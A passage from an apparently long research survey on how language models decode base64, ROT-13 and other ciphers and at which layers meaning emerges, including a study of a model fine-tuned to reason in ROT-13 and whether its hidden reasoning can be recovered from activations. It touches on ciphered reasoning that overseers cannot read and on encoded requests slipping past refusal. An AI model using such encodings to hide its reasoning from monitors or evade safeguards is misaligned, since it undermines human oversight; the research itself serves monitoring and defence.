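Small models did much worse. The benchmark's write-up calls models with 8 billion parameters "basically useless" and reports that the ability starts to appear at around 17 billion. The small models had some success with common words and technical text but struggled with anything random, which suggests that they had memorised particular strings. A model that has memorised `SGVsbG8=` as "Hello" could recognise it much as it recognises a foreign word, so the layer at which it does so may be a poor guide to the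 layer at which it would decode an unfamiliar string.

Developers don't set out to teach models base64. *LLMs Understand Base64*, a personal blog post, conjectures that models learn it because many web pages contain it and decoding it helps predict the text on those pages. The evidence that an encoding's frequency in the training data matters is better for shift ciphers.

### Why ROT-13 is easier than other shifts

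A computer program can decode every shift cipher equally easily, but in *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 failed at shifts of 2 and 12. It decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," but got the same sentence right in ROT-13, which is over 100 times more common than shift 12 in internet text. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) notes that shifts of 1 and 3 often appear in tutorials on deciphering. The paper treats a cipher as more complex if decoding it takes more intermediate steps. By that measure, ROT-13 would be the hardest shift if models counted along the alphabet, since it is the furthest from plaintext in either direction. It is instead among the easiest, which suggests that familiarity helps.

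GPT-4's wrong answer is a fluent English sentence of similar length, with the same kind of opening. GPT-4 seems to have filled in what it couldn't decode with something plausible. In a larger test in *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the plaintext was a likely sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was unlikely.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested models with and without room to write out their working. They told each model the shift and compared an open prompt with one that allowed only the final text. Under the open prompt, GPT-4o wrote out the letter mappings when decoding but not when encoding. The scores below give the share of ordinary English texts that GPT-4o got exactly right.

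| Task for GPT-4o | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, with written working | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Encoding, open prompt but no working | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of both tasks, final text only | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The last row averages decoding and encoding accuracy, but it still puts an upper limit on how well GPT-4o decoded. Even if the model failed every encoding task, its decoding accuracy without working was at most 0.22 at shift 6 and 0.08 at shift 9, compared with 0.80 and 0.68 with working. At shift 3, the average is consistent with almost anything from poor to perfect decoding.

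Musawi and Lu also asked for a lookup table of the alphabet, followed by the final text. GPT-4o's tables were always correct, yet its average score was 0.10 at shift 6 and 0.02 at shift 9. It could therefore produce the key but couldn't reliably apply it to whole words without writing out the steps. It also relied on the text being English. When the plaintext was nonsense words, its decoding accuracy with the steps written out fell from 1.00 to 0.28 at shift 3.

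These results are from December 2024, and later models may do better. Musawi and Lu didn't test ROT-13, the most familiar shift, so we can't assume that models would also score low on it without writing out their working.

### Other ciphers

Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) compared encodings more broadly in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization*, the same benchmark that measured how many more tokens Caesar text takes than its plaintext. They encrypted 501 texts in nine ways and asked models to identify the method and recover the text. They also invited the models to explain their steps, so the scores, which are again for exact matches, reflect decoding with written working.

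| Encoding | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar, shift 3 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Morse code | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Vigenère | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decrypt only the methods that occur in their training data and can't generalise to arbitrary substitutions. The table supports part of this. Atbash and Caesar both replace each letter with a fixed other letter, so GPT-4o's drop from 0.66 to 0.12 is unlikely to come from a difference in complexity. Vigenère is a weaker example because its shift changes from letter to letter according to a keyword, which makes it harder as well as rarer. And none of the nine methods is a random letter substitution, so the benchmark can't show whether models could apply one. (Substitutions taught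 in the prompt test this directly, with mixed results.)

### Translating a cipher and reasoning in it

Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, fine-tuned and prompted up to ten models to reason in each of 28 ciphers, then measured their accuracy on maths problems. Accuracy could drop significantly when models reasoned in a cipher, even if they could translate it accurately into English. Even frontier models struggled to reason in lesser-known ciphers, though they reasoned accurately in well-known ones such as ROT-13. The ability to reason in a cipher correlated with how common the cipher is in pretraining data and improved only slowly with more fine-tuning data.

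Translating ciphered text puts English words in the context, but when a model reasons in cipher, its earlier steps stay in cipher. Each time it uses one of those steps, it has to recover the content within its layers, work out the next step and write that step in cipher too.

The gap could therefore arise because decoding uses up layers that the model needs for the maths, which would fit the idea behind the late-decoding hypothesis. But trouble writing the cipher or errors that build up over a long chain of steps would produce the same drop, so we can't identify the cause from accuracy alone.

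The good results in ROT-13 are the best behavioural evidence that frontier models can read a cipher and use its content without writing the plaintext anywhere. But a model might solve an easy problem inside its layers and make little use of its own ciphered notes, so the evidence is weaker when the problems are easier.

### The models that researchers can inspect

Outside researchers can't read the activations of Claude, GPT or Gemini, which do best in most of these tests, because they don't have access to the weights. They usually work instead with open models small enough to run cheaply, and many of those can't decode the text.

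For their tests with encoded requests in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct out of the base64 test because it couldn't decode base64. They dropped ROT-13 entirely because neither Llama nor the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could decode it. In Musawi and Lu's tests, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-7B got no text exactly right at shifts of 3, 6 or 9, even when they were free to write out their working. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.14 at shift 3 for encoding and decoding ordinary English. Fang and Marks fine-tuned their model because prompting alone didn't get any of the open models they tried to reason coherently in ROT-13.

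A model that scores zero on exact matches may still recover part of the text. With English plaintexts, Llama 3.1 70B got the first character of its output right 26.5% of the time, compared with about 4% for a letter picked at random. By the third character, its accuracy had fallen to 14%. These figures combine encoding and decoding, and some first letters are easier to guess than others, but the model probably worked out some of the mappings. A sensitive probe might detect traces of this, but any emergence depth it gave would then be for scattered letters or the occasional common word, not the meaning of a request.

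Scale alone doesn't explain the failures, since Llama 3.1 70B also scored zero. Most of the open models in these tests date from 2024, so the mismatch may partly reflect which models researchers chose. DeepSeek's chatbot, which runs on an open model, decoded Sweigart's sentence, but it wrote out the letters to do so. The two larger Qwen2.5 models are more practical to study because they are open and fairly small. Orgad and colleagues kept both in their base64 test, so they can read at least some base64. Developers can also inspect their own closed models, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in experiments that included a Caesar cipher task.

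If an open model can't read an encoding without writing out the plaintext, researchers first have to teach it to, by fine-tuning it on a cipher or explaining a substitution in the prompt. The layers they then measure may differ from those used by a model that learned ROT-13 from forum posts during pretraining.

For any of these models, the most useful check is to test decoding on the same messages used for the probe, without letting the model write any plaintext. Suppose a model correctly answers questions on 40 of 100 ROT-13 messages, after a correction for guessing. If the probe's score rises at layer 20 for those 40 and stays at chance for the other 60, layer 20 is a plausible emergence depth. Averaging over all 100 would mix messages the model decodes late with messages it doesn't decode.

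## How word fragments and base64 strings become words

Language models do something like decoding all the time, because tokenizers split many ordinary words into pieces, people misspell words, and some prompts are in languages that made up little of the training data. The layers where a model recovers words from this easier text give a baseline for judging whether, for example, layer 20 is late for the same model to recover a ROT-13 word.

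### Split and misspelled words

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that normally reach Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model, as single tokens, and cut them into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats". They fed in each split word after the 100 tokens that came before it in the original text, then looked for the whole word in the residual stream at the last piece. Because the logit lens predicts the following word, they compared the vectors with the model's input embeddings instead of the rows of its output matrix. (The same change would suit ciphered text.)

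From layer 8 onward, the closest embedding was often that of the whole word. The share of words recovered this way peaked at more than 80% at layer 15 and then fell, possibly because the vector was turning into a prediction of the next token. When Kaplan and colleagues instead introduced typos by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, the share again peaked around layer 15, but at only about 40%.

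Many words have no token of their own, so there is no single embedding to compare them with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, inserting the vector from the word's last token into a prompt and having the model repeat the word. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 worked best, and the model wrote out the right word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may need more layers than these results suggest to assemble a word, since it could finish assembling it after the insertion.

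Later layers rely on the assembled word. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries in two and asked Llama2-7B for their capitals. It answered 88% correctly, compared with 95% for whole names. When they deleted the MLP outputs that pointed to the country's name, which occurred in about 5% of layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Deleting the same number of outputs at random lowered accuracy to 74%, so most of the drop came from losing the name itself.

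Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, place the process much earlier in the same model. They paired split words that end in the same token, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Llama2-7B reconstructs "poor" well from its pieces and "error" badly. At layer 30, the vector at "or" has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the single-token vector for "poor", compared with 0.48 for "error". Busigin and Pinter copied the vector at the shared last token from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time, and checked whether the model then represented the successful word. By layer 2 (counting from zero), copying closed 80% of the gap between the two runs.

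They traced this to two steps in layer 1. Attention carries a weak signal from the first piece to the last, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece. When the combination fails, the model can treat the last piece as the start of something new. Given "advance" + "d", for example, it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", but after "ad" + "vanced" it predicted "technology", much as it would after the whole word.

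The gap between layer 2 and layers 8 to 15 comes from the difference between the two measures. Copying can succeed before the model has finished assembling the word, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' lens detects the word only once the vector resembles its embedding. Some evidence suggests that most of the assembly happens early. When Busigin and Pinter deleted the output of any single MLP after layer 3, the final representation barely changed. But they deleted only one layer's output at a time, so several later layers could still share some of the assembly.

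Words split into more pieces need more layers. Going from two pieces to three added about three layers, but each further piece added less than one, so a word in six pieces reached the 80% mark by layer 6. Across twelve models from eight families, the process took place in the first 6% to 30% of layers. Models that use RoPE, which gives attention the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten.

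Ciphertext breaks into more tokens than plaintext, but these results suggest that fragmentation alone should delay the recovery of a six-token ciphered word by only a few layers. If the word first appeared at layer 20 of 32, something else, such as converting the letters, would have to explain the rest of the delay. The comparison is imperfect because Busigin and Pinter studied only words that the tokenizer can represent as one token, and the pieces still spelled those words correctly.

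### Foreign text

Foreign words resemble ciphertext in a different way, since even when spelled correctly they can look nothing like their English equivalents. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, it measured the cosine similarity between a sentence and its translation at the last token, then subtracted the average similarity for sentences that didn't match. The difference was largest in the middle layers. Arithmetic in digits and in words ("5+3" and "five plus three") gave a similar result in the early-to-middle layers.

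They also gave Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, and used the logit lens to compare the next Chinese token with its English translation. Up to layer 17, neither scored better than chance. From then until layer 31, the English token scored substantially higher. This is much later than for split words, but some of the delay must come from working out how the passage continues, since the lens was tracking a word the model had yet to read.

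*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) found the same order in Llama-2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers. One prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". On prompts like this, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent ("flower") had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it and spiked in the last five layers. Those five layers are 16% of the smallest model but only 6% of the largest. If converting an answer to its output spelling takes a fixed number of layers, it will appear to happen later in bigger models when depth is measured as a fraction of total layers.

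Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because fitting it to non-English output would have removed the English from its readings. They propose that the middle layers work with concepts whose vectors lie closer to English tokens than to those of other languages, but they don't claim that the model translates everything into English.

The language the logit lens shows depends on the model's training data. When Wu and colleagues gave English text to Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, its middle-layer vectors were closer to Chinese tokens than to English ones. For BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, the lens mostly produced symbols with no clear meaning, even though the model's vectors for translated sentences were still similar. A model could likewise recover the meaning of an encoded sentence in its middle layers without the lens showing any English words.

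The evidence on writing is more about how often English appears than where in the network it appears. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared inside the network. When the models wrote in Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. The words that appeared in English were mostly nouns and verbs. The Llama and Aya models, at least, often produced grammatical words directly in the output language. A cipher rewrites every word, so a study of ciphered writing that checked only nouns could overstate how much of the text passes through English.

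Transliteration, which changes a word's script but not the word itself, is even closer to a letter cipher. When Gurgurov and colleagues asked models to convert Malayalam words into scripts such as Devanagari and Greek, the logit lens showed pieces of the word in Latin letters before the output script appeared. In one example from the 40-layer Llama-2-13B, these pieces appeared from about layer 20. Their larger count for Llama-3.1-8B covers only the last ten layers, so it can't show where the Latin pieces first appeared.

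The table collects the depths for models with 32 layers. The last row is for Llama-3 8B and the others are for Llama2-7B.

| Text | What the researchers measured | Layer | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in two pieces | Copied vector closes 80% of the gap | 2 | 0.06 | Busigin and Pinter |
| Word in six pieces | Copied vector closes 80% of the gap | 6 | 0.19 | Busigin and Pinter |
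| Word with no token of its own | Best layers for repeating the word with Patchscopes | 5–7 | 0.16–0.22 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Word in two to five pieces | Peak match with the word's embedding | 15 | 0.47 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Misspelled word | Peak match with the word's embedding | about 15 | 0.47 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Chinese text | Logit lens favours the English for the next word | 17–31 | 0.53–0.97 | Wu and colleagues |

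The meaning of encoded text therefore emerges late only if it appears at a greater depth than the meaning of readable text does in the same model, by the same measure. A logit-lens reading at a relative depth of 0.6 would look very late compared with the split words but normal compared with the Chinese text.

### Why one word has several base64 spellings

A letter cipher such as ROT-13 spells a word the same way wherever it occurs, so "cat" is always "png". In base64, the spelling also depends on the word's position.

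Base64 encodes bytes, which are groups of eight bits. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark takes up one byte. The encoder takes three bytes (24 bits), splits them into four sets of six bits and writes one of 64 characters for each set. A to Z stand for the values 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, and + and / for 62 and 63.

| Step | Result for "cat" |
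|---|---|
| Three bytes | `01100011 01100001 01110100` |
| Four sets of six bits | `011000 110110 000101 110100` |
| Values | 24, 54, 5, 52 |
| Characters | `Y2F0` |

Putting a space in front of the text shifts every letter by one byte, so the encoder splits the letters in different places. Adding two characters changes the splits again, and adding three restores the original pattern. If the last group is incomplete, the encoder pads it with equals signs.

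| Text | Base64 | Characters that "cat" alone determines |
|---|---|---|
| `cat` | `Y2F0` | `Y2F0` |
| ` cat` | `IGNhdA==` | `Nhd` |
| `a cat` | `YSBjYXQ=` | `jYX` |

The three spellings have almost nothing in common, and the characters at the edges also depend on the neighbouring letters. In the second row, the G combines the last two bits of the space with the first four bits of "c". The word "scat" has the same alignment, but its encoding, `c2NhdA==`, has a 2 in place of the G. In the sample sentence from the start of this reference, "come" is split across two groups, `dCBj` and `b21l`, and its first letter shares a group with the end of "don't".

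To decode such a string by the textbook method, a network would have to:

1. work out which characters each token contains;
2. find where each character falls in its group of four, by adding up the lengths of the earlier tokens;
3. convert each character to six bits;
4. join bits from neighbouring characters into bytes;
5. convert each byte to a letter;
6. assemble the letters into a word.

ROT-13 needs only the first and last of these steps, with a letter swap in between. Tokenizers make the counting in step 2 harder because they don't split base64 at the boundaries between groups. A token can be one digit, two letters, or a string as long as `ICAgICAg`, which encodes six spaces.

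A trained network could take shortcuts. Each plaintext letter depends on only two neighbouring characters and their place in the group, so a network could learn steps 3 to 5 as a single lookup. For example, "Y" followed by "2" at the start of a group always means "c". The network also might not need to count characters to find where each group starts, because ordinary text leaves a pattern in the encoding. Whenever the second of a group's three bytes is a lower-case letter, the group's second character must be G, H, W, X, m, n, 2 or 3. Those are only eight of the 64 characters, so a few groups of text would usually be enough to reveal the alignment. For common strings, the network could skip the procedure and memorise each of a word's spellings.

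The number of layers this takes is an open question. If a network decodes letters and then assembles them into a word, that word should appear no earlier than a word split into fragments does by the same measure, but memorised strings could appear sooner.

### Base64 features in a one-layer model

The best-known study of the inside of a model that processes base64 is Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and analysed it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large set of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. They call these directions features and interpret each one by looking at the text that activates it.

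With 512 features, the autoencoder found one for base64, which was active on every token of a base64 string and made further base64 tokens more likely. With 4,096 features, it found three, including one that responded mainly to letters and another that responded mainly to digits. If the current token is a single digit, the next one can't begin with a digit, because the tokenizer would have merged the two, so the digit feature gave digits much lower scores as the next token. The difference between the letter and digit features therefore came from how the tokenizer splits strings, which is unrelated to what the strings encode.

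The remaining feature seemed to respond to some strings and not others for no obvious reason. One of the paper's authors, posting as thebasepoint (2023), recounts that a colleague, Brian Chen, noticed that it responded strongly to `ICAg`, the encoding of three spaces. Chen then decoded the examples that activated the feature and got readable text, usually snippets of code. The paper reports, a little more cautiously, that the examples that activated the feature most strongly contained substrings that decode to ordinary text characters (ASCII), while the top examples for the letter and digit features did not.

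Bricken and colleagues didn't know where the groups of four characters began, so for each example they chose the substring that gave the most printable characters. This makes readable text easier to find, but they still found none in the other two features' top examples, so the difference between the features is probably real.

But a feature can respond to base64-encoded text without decoding any of it. The pattern in the second character of each group is enough to separate encoded English from encoded random data, and tokens such as `ICAgICAg` are by themselves strong evidence of encoded text. Bricken and colleagues also did not report that the feature distinguishes one message from another. To show that the network had recovered "cat", a feature would have to respond to all three spellings of "cat" and stay inactive for "dog".

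A one-layer model shows that a single layer is enough to recognise base64 and to separate some text-bearing strings from others. A deep model could therefore do the same near its input, long before it recovers any words, so a probe that scored well on base64 in the first few layers might be detecting only these distinctions. A one-layer model can't show at what depth anything emerges, because it has no other layers to compare. It also can't decode letters in one layer and assemble them in a later one, as a deep network could.

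### Base64 in deep models

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that used a lens, a probe or a sparse autoencoder to measure the layer at which a deep model recovers the content of harmless base64. In the closest work, researchers ran harm detectors on base64 requests. These detectors test for one broad property rather than the words themselves.

The alignment problem suggests a direct test. A researcher could encode the same message with no space, one space or two spaces in front. The plaintext would barely change, but the three encoded strings would share almost no sequences of characters. At each layer, the researcher would then measure the similarity between the vectors for the three versions, following Wu and colleagues, and subtract the similarity between unrelated messages of the same length. In early layers, the difference should be near zero because the strings have so little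 in common. The layer at which it rose would be an emergence depth for the message's content. The test wouldn't require the model to represent the content in English, so it would avoid the problem the logit lens had with BLOOM. The two larger Qwen2.5 models would be good candidates.

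## A model trained to write in ROT-13

Researchers have looked inside a deep model for the plaintext of ROT-13, but not of base64. In December 2025, Fang and Marks published a study of a model that writes in ROT-13. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they tested whether someone who didn't know the code could recover that reasoning from the model's activations. One of their measures peaked early in the network and another peaked late.

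### How the model learned the cipher

Fang and Marks fine-tuned a model to reason in ROT-13 after they couldn't get open models to do it by prompting, even for a question as simple as the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku could do it from a prompt alone, but its weights aren't public.

The researchers took 100,000 short prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, had the model respond in English, and converted its reasoning into ROT-13. Filtering left 85,500 training examples. The prompts and final answers stayed in readable text, so the only ROT-13 the model had to read was its own. Each response was cut off at 2,048 tokens, so some examples ended before the answer and gave the model no practice in answering from encoded reasoning.

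For the training itself, they used low-rank adapters, which freeze each original weight matrix W and add a small trainable correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

A has only r rows and B only r columns, so their product can change W in at most r independent directions. Fang and Marks used r = 8 and α = 16. For an 8,192 by 8,192 attention matrix, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 67 million. They adapted the attention and MLP matrices but not the embedding table or the output matrix W_U. The logit lens therefore uses the same rows for English tokens in the trained model as in the original.

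The test set had 50 questions that each needed two intermediate steps. To name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, for instance, the model had to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. Allowing for typos, its encoded reasoning named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time. The 72% is a rough figure because Claude Sonnet 4 generated 45 of the questions and the answer key contains mistakes. For example, the key lists New York as the birthplace of Elizabeth Blackwell, who was born in England.

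Fang and Marks don't report the model's accuracy without reasoning, so we can't tell from its score how much it relied on its ROT-13 notes. It answered correctly more often when the notes spelled the state's name well. The model may have read the state from its notes, or it may have identified the state before writing them and therefore spelled it well.

### English words near layer 58

At each point in the encoded reasoning, Fang and Marks checked whether the logit lens showed the English translation of the word the model was writing. Averaged over all 50 transcripts, the probability of a match was low at layer 40 and peaked near layer 58. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 layers for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, as does a configuration file for the DeepSeek model on Hugging Face, so the peak is at a relative depth of about 0.73.

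The paper prints the lens's top tokens for a question about the US president in 1905. The excerpts below line up only roughly with the plaintext, because the transcripts leave out repeated words.

| Plaintext of the reasoning | Logit lens at layer 40 (0.50) | Logit lens at layer 60 (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| need to find out | need needs information know | need q find q out |
| where Theodore Roosevelt was born | where Mr t Ung ed pite inton ington velt Rough born | where TR Theodore ed ore Roosevelt TR was born |
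| the capital of New York is Albany | state en state ost fist cities ization sorts | capital capt ital city New NY Albany ork state Albany |

At layer 40, the lens sometimes showed words related in meaning to the ones the model was writing. For "find out" it showed "information" and "know", and for one "So" it showed the Chinese word for "therefore". The score excludes these because it counts only the exact English word. Other words, including "Albany", the answer to the question, don't appear anywhere in the layer-40 transcript.

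At layer 60, the lens showed English words alongside pieces of their ROT-13 spelling. In ROT-13, "need" is "arrq" and "find" is "svaq", so the stray "q" after each word is its last letter in cipher. The lens also showed the ends of words, such as "ore" from "Theodore", presumably because the model had already written the cipher for the beginning. To pick the right ending, the model has to know how much of the word it has written. This is some evidence that it was reading its own ciphertext, though it might only need to count the pieces.

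Some words in the lens can't have come from reading the cipher, because the model hadn't written them at that point. When the model wrote the equivalent of "because I've heard that Albany is the capital", the layer-60 transcript showed "Albany" right after "because". In a question about the secretary of state in 2009, the layer-58 transcript repeatedly showed "Cond" before it showed "Clinton", presumably for Condoleezza Rice, who held the office until January of that year. The encoded reasoning never mentioned her, so the lens was picking up a candidate answer that the model didn't write down.

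Fang and Marks also tried to turn these transcripts into readable English by having a small Llama model rewrite each one as a paragraph. A larger one graded how closely the result matched the true reasoning. Paragraphs from layer 58 scored much better than those from layer 40. Averaging over neighbouring layers barely helped, but keeping only the tokens with high scores helped a lot. These grades are a less direct measure of what the layers contained, because the rewriting model filled gaps from its own knowledge. It gave Sally Ride's birth year as 1951, which the encoded reasoning never stated, and it expanded "Cond" into a whole sentence about Rice serving under George W. Bush.

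### Concepts near layer 20

In an appendix, Fang and Marks repeated the search with concept vectors for the people and states in the intermediate steps. To make the vector for Sally Ride, they gave the model an empty reasoning section followed by her name in plain English, saved the activations at the last token at every layer, and subtracted the activations for random words. They then computed the cosine similarity between each vector and the model's activations as it reasoned in ROT-13.

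At layer 26, the similarity peaked around the places where the encoded text mentioned the concept, while the similarity for a random control did not. The gap between the two was largest near layer 20, a relative depth of 0.25, and then shrank slowly.

The concept-vector score was highest at layer 20, and the logit-lens score was highest at layer 58. These layers are not emergence depths, because an emergence depth is the layer where a score first passes a threshold. With any threshold below the peak, the emergence depth would be earlier than layer 20 for the concept vectors and earlier than layer 58 for the logit lens.

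### Why the two depths are so far apart

| | Concept vectors | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a match | Resemblance to the activations after a plain-English name | The exact English word as the top token |
| Words tested | People and states | Every word in the reasoning |
| Peak | Near layer 20 (0.25) | Near layer 58 (0.73) |

The peaks are 38 layers apart, almost half the network. Much of the gap is probably because the two methods detect the word in different forms. Fang and Marks made a separate concept vector for each layer from that layer's activations, so their method still works if the model represents Sally Ride differently at layer 20 and layer 70. The logit lens can find a word only once the model has converted it into output form, and there is little benefit to doing that many layers before the output.

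The slow decline after layer 20 doesn't mean that the model was losing the concept. Near the top of the network, the vector after the plain-English name "Sally Ride" mostly reflects what should come next, perhaps "was" or a comma, while in the encoded reasoning the top layers are preparing more ciphertext. The two vectors should therefore become less similar even if the model still represents Ride in both cases. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows this shift in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model was asked to count to five while introspecting, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" stayed near the top of the Jacobian lens ranking until the last few layers, where the next token replaced them.

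The layer-20 result is evidence that, a quarter of the way up, the network contains something specific to a person or state near where the ciphertext names it. The layer-58 result is evidence that the model prepares English words in its upper layers while it writes ROT-13. Neither result shows that the model uses what the method found, because Fang and Marks didn't delete or swap anything. Gurgurov and colleagues give the same caution about their own logit-lens readings.

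The early result matters more for the late-decoding hypothesis. If a model that was only reading ROT-13 also had the concept by layer 20, 60 layers could still act on it, so late decoding would be an unlikely reason for the model failing to refuse. But the concept could be present by layer 20 for several reasons that don't involve decoding.

### English before encoding

The simplest explanation for the late English is that it is the word the model was about to encode. *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, a 2025 workshop paper by Gross, Kaya and colleagues, found the same order in smaller models that were prompted to write in cipher without fine-tuning. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote "water" as "w4t3r" in leetspeak, which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits, the logit lens showed "water" around layers 22 to 24 of 32, a relative depth of 0.69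 to 0.75. The model began to split the word at layer 28 and substituted the digits only in the last two layers. In Qwen3 8B, the English word appeared at layer 32 of 36, and the ciphered characters again appeared in the last two layers.

The 0.73 for ROT-13 in the DeepSeek model falls within the 0.69 to 0.75 range for leetspeak in Llama 3.1 8B. This is suggestive, though leetspeak is a much lighter encoding than ROT-13. Gross and colleagues couldn't make the comparison using ROT-13 in Llama because Llama got none of their 30 ROT-13 prompts right.

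They also found an exception when Gemma 2 9B wrote words in base64. The lens showed the first two encoded characters without ever showing the English word. The test used 15 common words, so Gemma may have memorised their base64 spellings. Either way, a model can write encoded text without the English appearing in the lens.

Gross and colleagues also ran the task in reverse, giving the models a word in cipher and asking for the English. The lens showed the whole word rather than one letter at a time. This direction is closer to what we want, because the model had to read the cipher. But the model was also about to output the English word, so English in the upper layers would be unsurprising whichever layer decoded the cipher. The paper doesn't give layer numbers for this direction.

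This explanation works less well for the concept vectors, whose peak comes 60 layers before the output. Still, a model could represent Sally Ride at layer 20 because it plans to write about her, rather than because it has decoded the letters "Fnyyl Evqr".

### Clues from the plain-English question

The model's prompt also contained the question in readable English. The question doesn't name Sally Ride, but "first American woman to fly in space" is enough to identify her. *Hopping Too Late* found that models often resolve the first step of such questions in their lower layers. The DeepSeek model could therefore have identified Ride while processing the question, and attention could have carried that information to the encoded reasoning. The "Cond" readings suggest that something like this happened, since nothing in the ciphertext pointed to Rice.

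The concept vectors give some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which Ride is just present in the background from the question onward. In that case, the similarity should have been about the same at every token, but it rose around the encoded mentions. This rise doesn't distinguish decoding from planning, because retrieving the name from the question is also most useful when the model is about to write it.

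One way to investigate would be to compare what probes find in the question and in the written reasoning. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) does this for readable text, probing for the unstated middle step of a two-step question. It tests the last token of the subject in the question and the corresponding token in the first step of the model's reasoning. If the same probes found "Sally Ride" at the question in the ROT-13 model, also finding her in the encoded reasoning would be poor evidence that the model had decoded it.

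A stronger test would pair a question about one subject with ciphertext about another. A researcher could ask about Sally Ride in English, then replace the model's encoded reasoning with a ROT-13 passage about Mark Twain. The model wouldn't have planned that passage, and the question wouldn't hint at Twain. If the concept vector for Twain still rose near layer 20 at "Znex Gjnva", the model would almost certainly have got the concept from the ciphertext.

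### What low-rank training may have preserved

Another limitation, which Fang and Marks acknowledge, is that English in the middle layers may mostly reflect how they trained the model. Their training examples were the original model's own English reasoning, respelled in ROT-13, and their adapters could change each matrix in only eight directions. The easiest way to fit those examples may have been to leave the middle layers unchanged and add a translation step near each end of the network.

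They expect that encoded reasoning outside the laboratory would more likely come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good final answers and could produce codes that don't map neatly onto English. A model that learned ROT-13 in pretraining also differs from the DeepSeek model. It saw the cipher among billions of other documents, while all its weights could change, and might decode it at an earlier or later layer.

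A layer depth measured with ROT-13 may also not apply to the less familiar ciphers that models had trouble with in tests by Guo and colleagues.

### A test with ROT-13 input

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the study or a version in which the model reads ROT-13 that someone else wrote. Such a test would need content that the model can't guess and a context with no plaintext in it. For example, the model might receive this message and question:

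`Gur cnepry sbe Aben pbagnvaf n ivbyva. Pna Aben cynl vg?`

The plaintext is "The parcel for Nora contains a violin. Can Nora play it?" The researcher would choose the object at random for each message, so that half the parcels contain something nobody could play, such as a kettle. The model would have to answer yes or no without reasoning first.

The researcher would measure the activations at the last letter of "ivbyva". The question comes later, so they can't depend on it, and the model has no plan to write the word. If the activations resemble the vector for "violin" more than the vector for "kettle", the information must have come from the cipher. The researcher would record the first layer where this happens reliably, using only the messages that the model answers correctly, then do the same with the message in plain English. If the plain-English message passed the threshold at layer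 6 and the ROT-13 one at layer 16, decoding would have taken 10 layers, or 0.125 of the network. If the ROT-13 message didn't pass until layer 50, the peak near layer 20 in the original study would probably have come from planning or from the English question.

Swapping the "violin" and "kettle" directions would then show where the model relies on the decoded word, with scrambled messages as a control.

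The DeepSeek model may fail the behavioural part of this test because its training prompts were all readable. It might need further training on encoded prompts with readable answers, which would teach it to read ROT-13 without teaching it to write out a translation. The researcher could do this training once with rank-8 adapters and once by updating all the weights. If the word emerged at a similar layer both times, low-rank training would be unlikely to explain the result.

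## Substitutions learned from the prompt

The DeepSeek model learned ROT-13 in training, but the key to a random substitution exists only in the prompt, either as a stated codebook or as a pattern the model has to infer from examples. The model must bring information about the key from earlier tokens to the encoded word before it can decode it. A model that has memorised ROT-13 can skip this step, so plaintext might emerge in a later layer under a random substitution than under a familiar cipher.

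### Fixed and random token swaps

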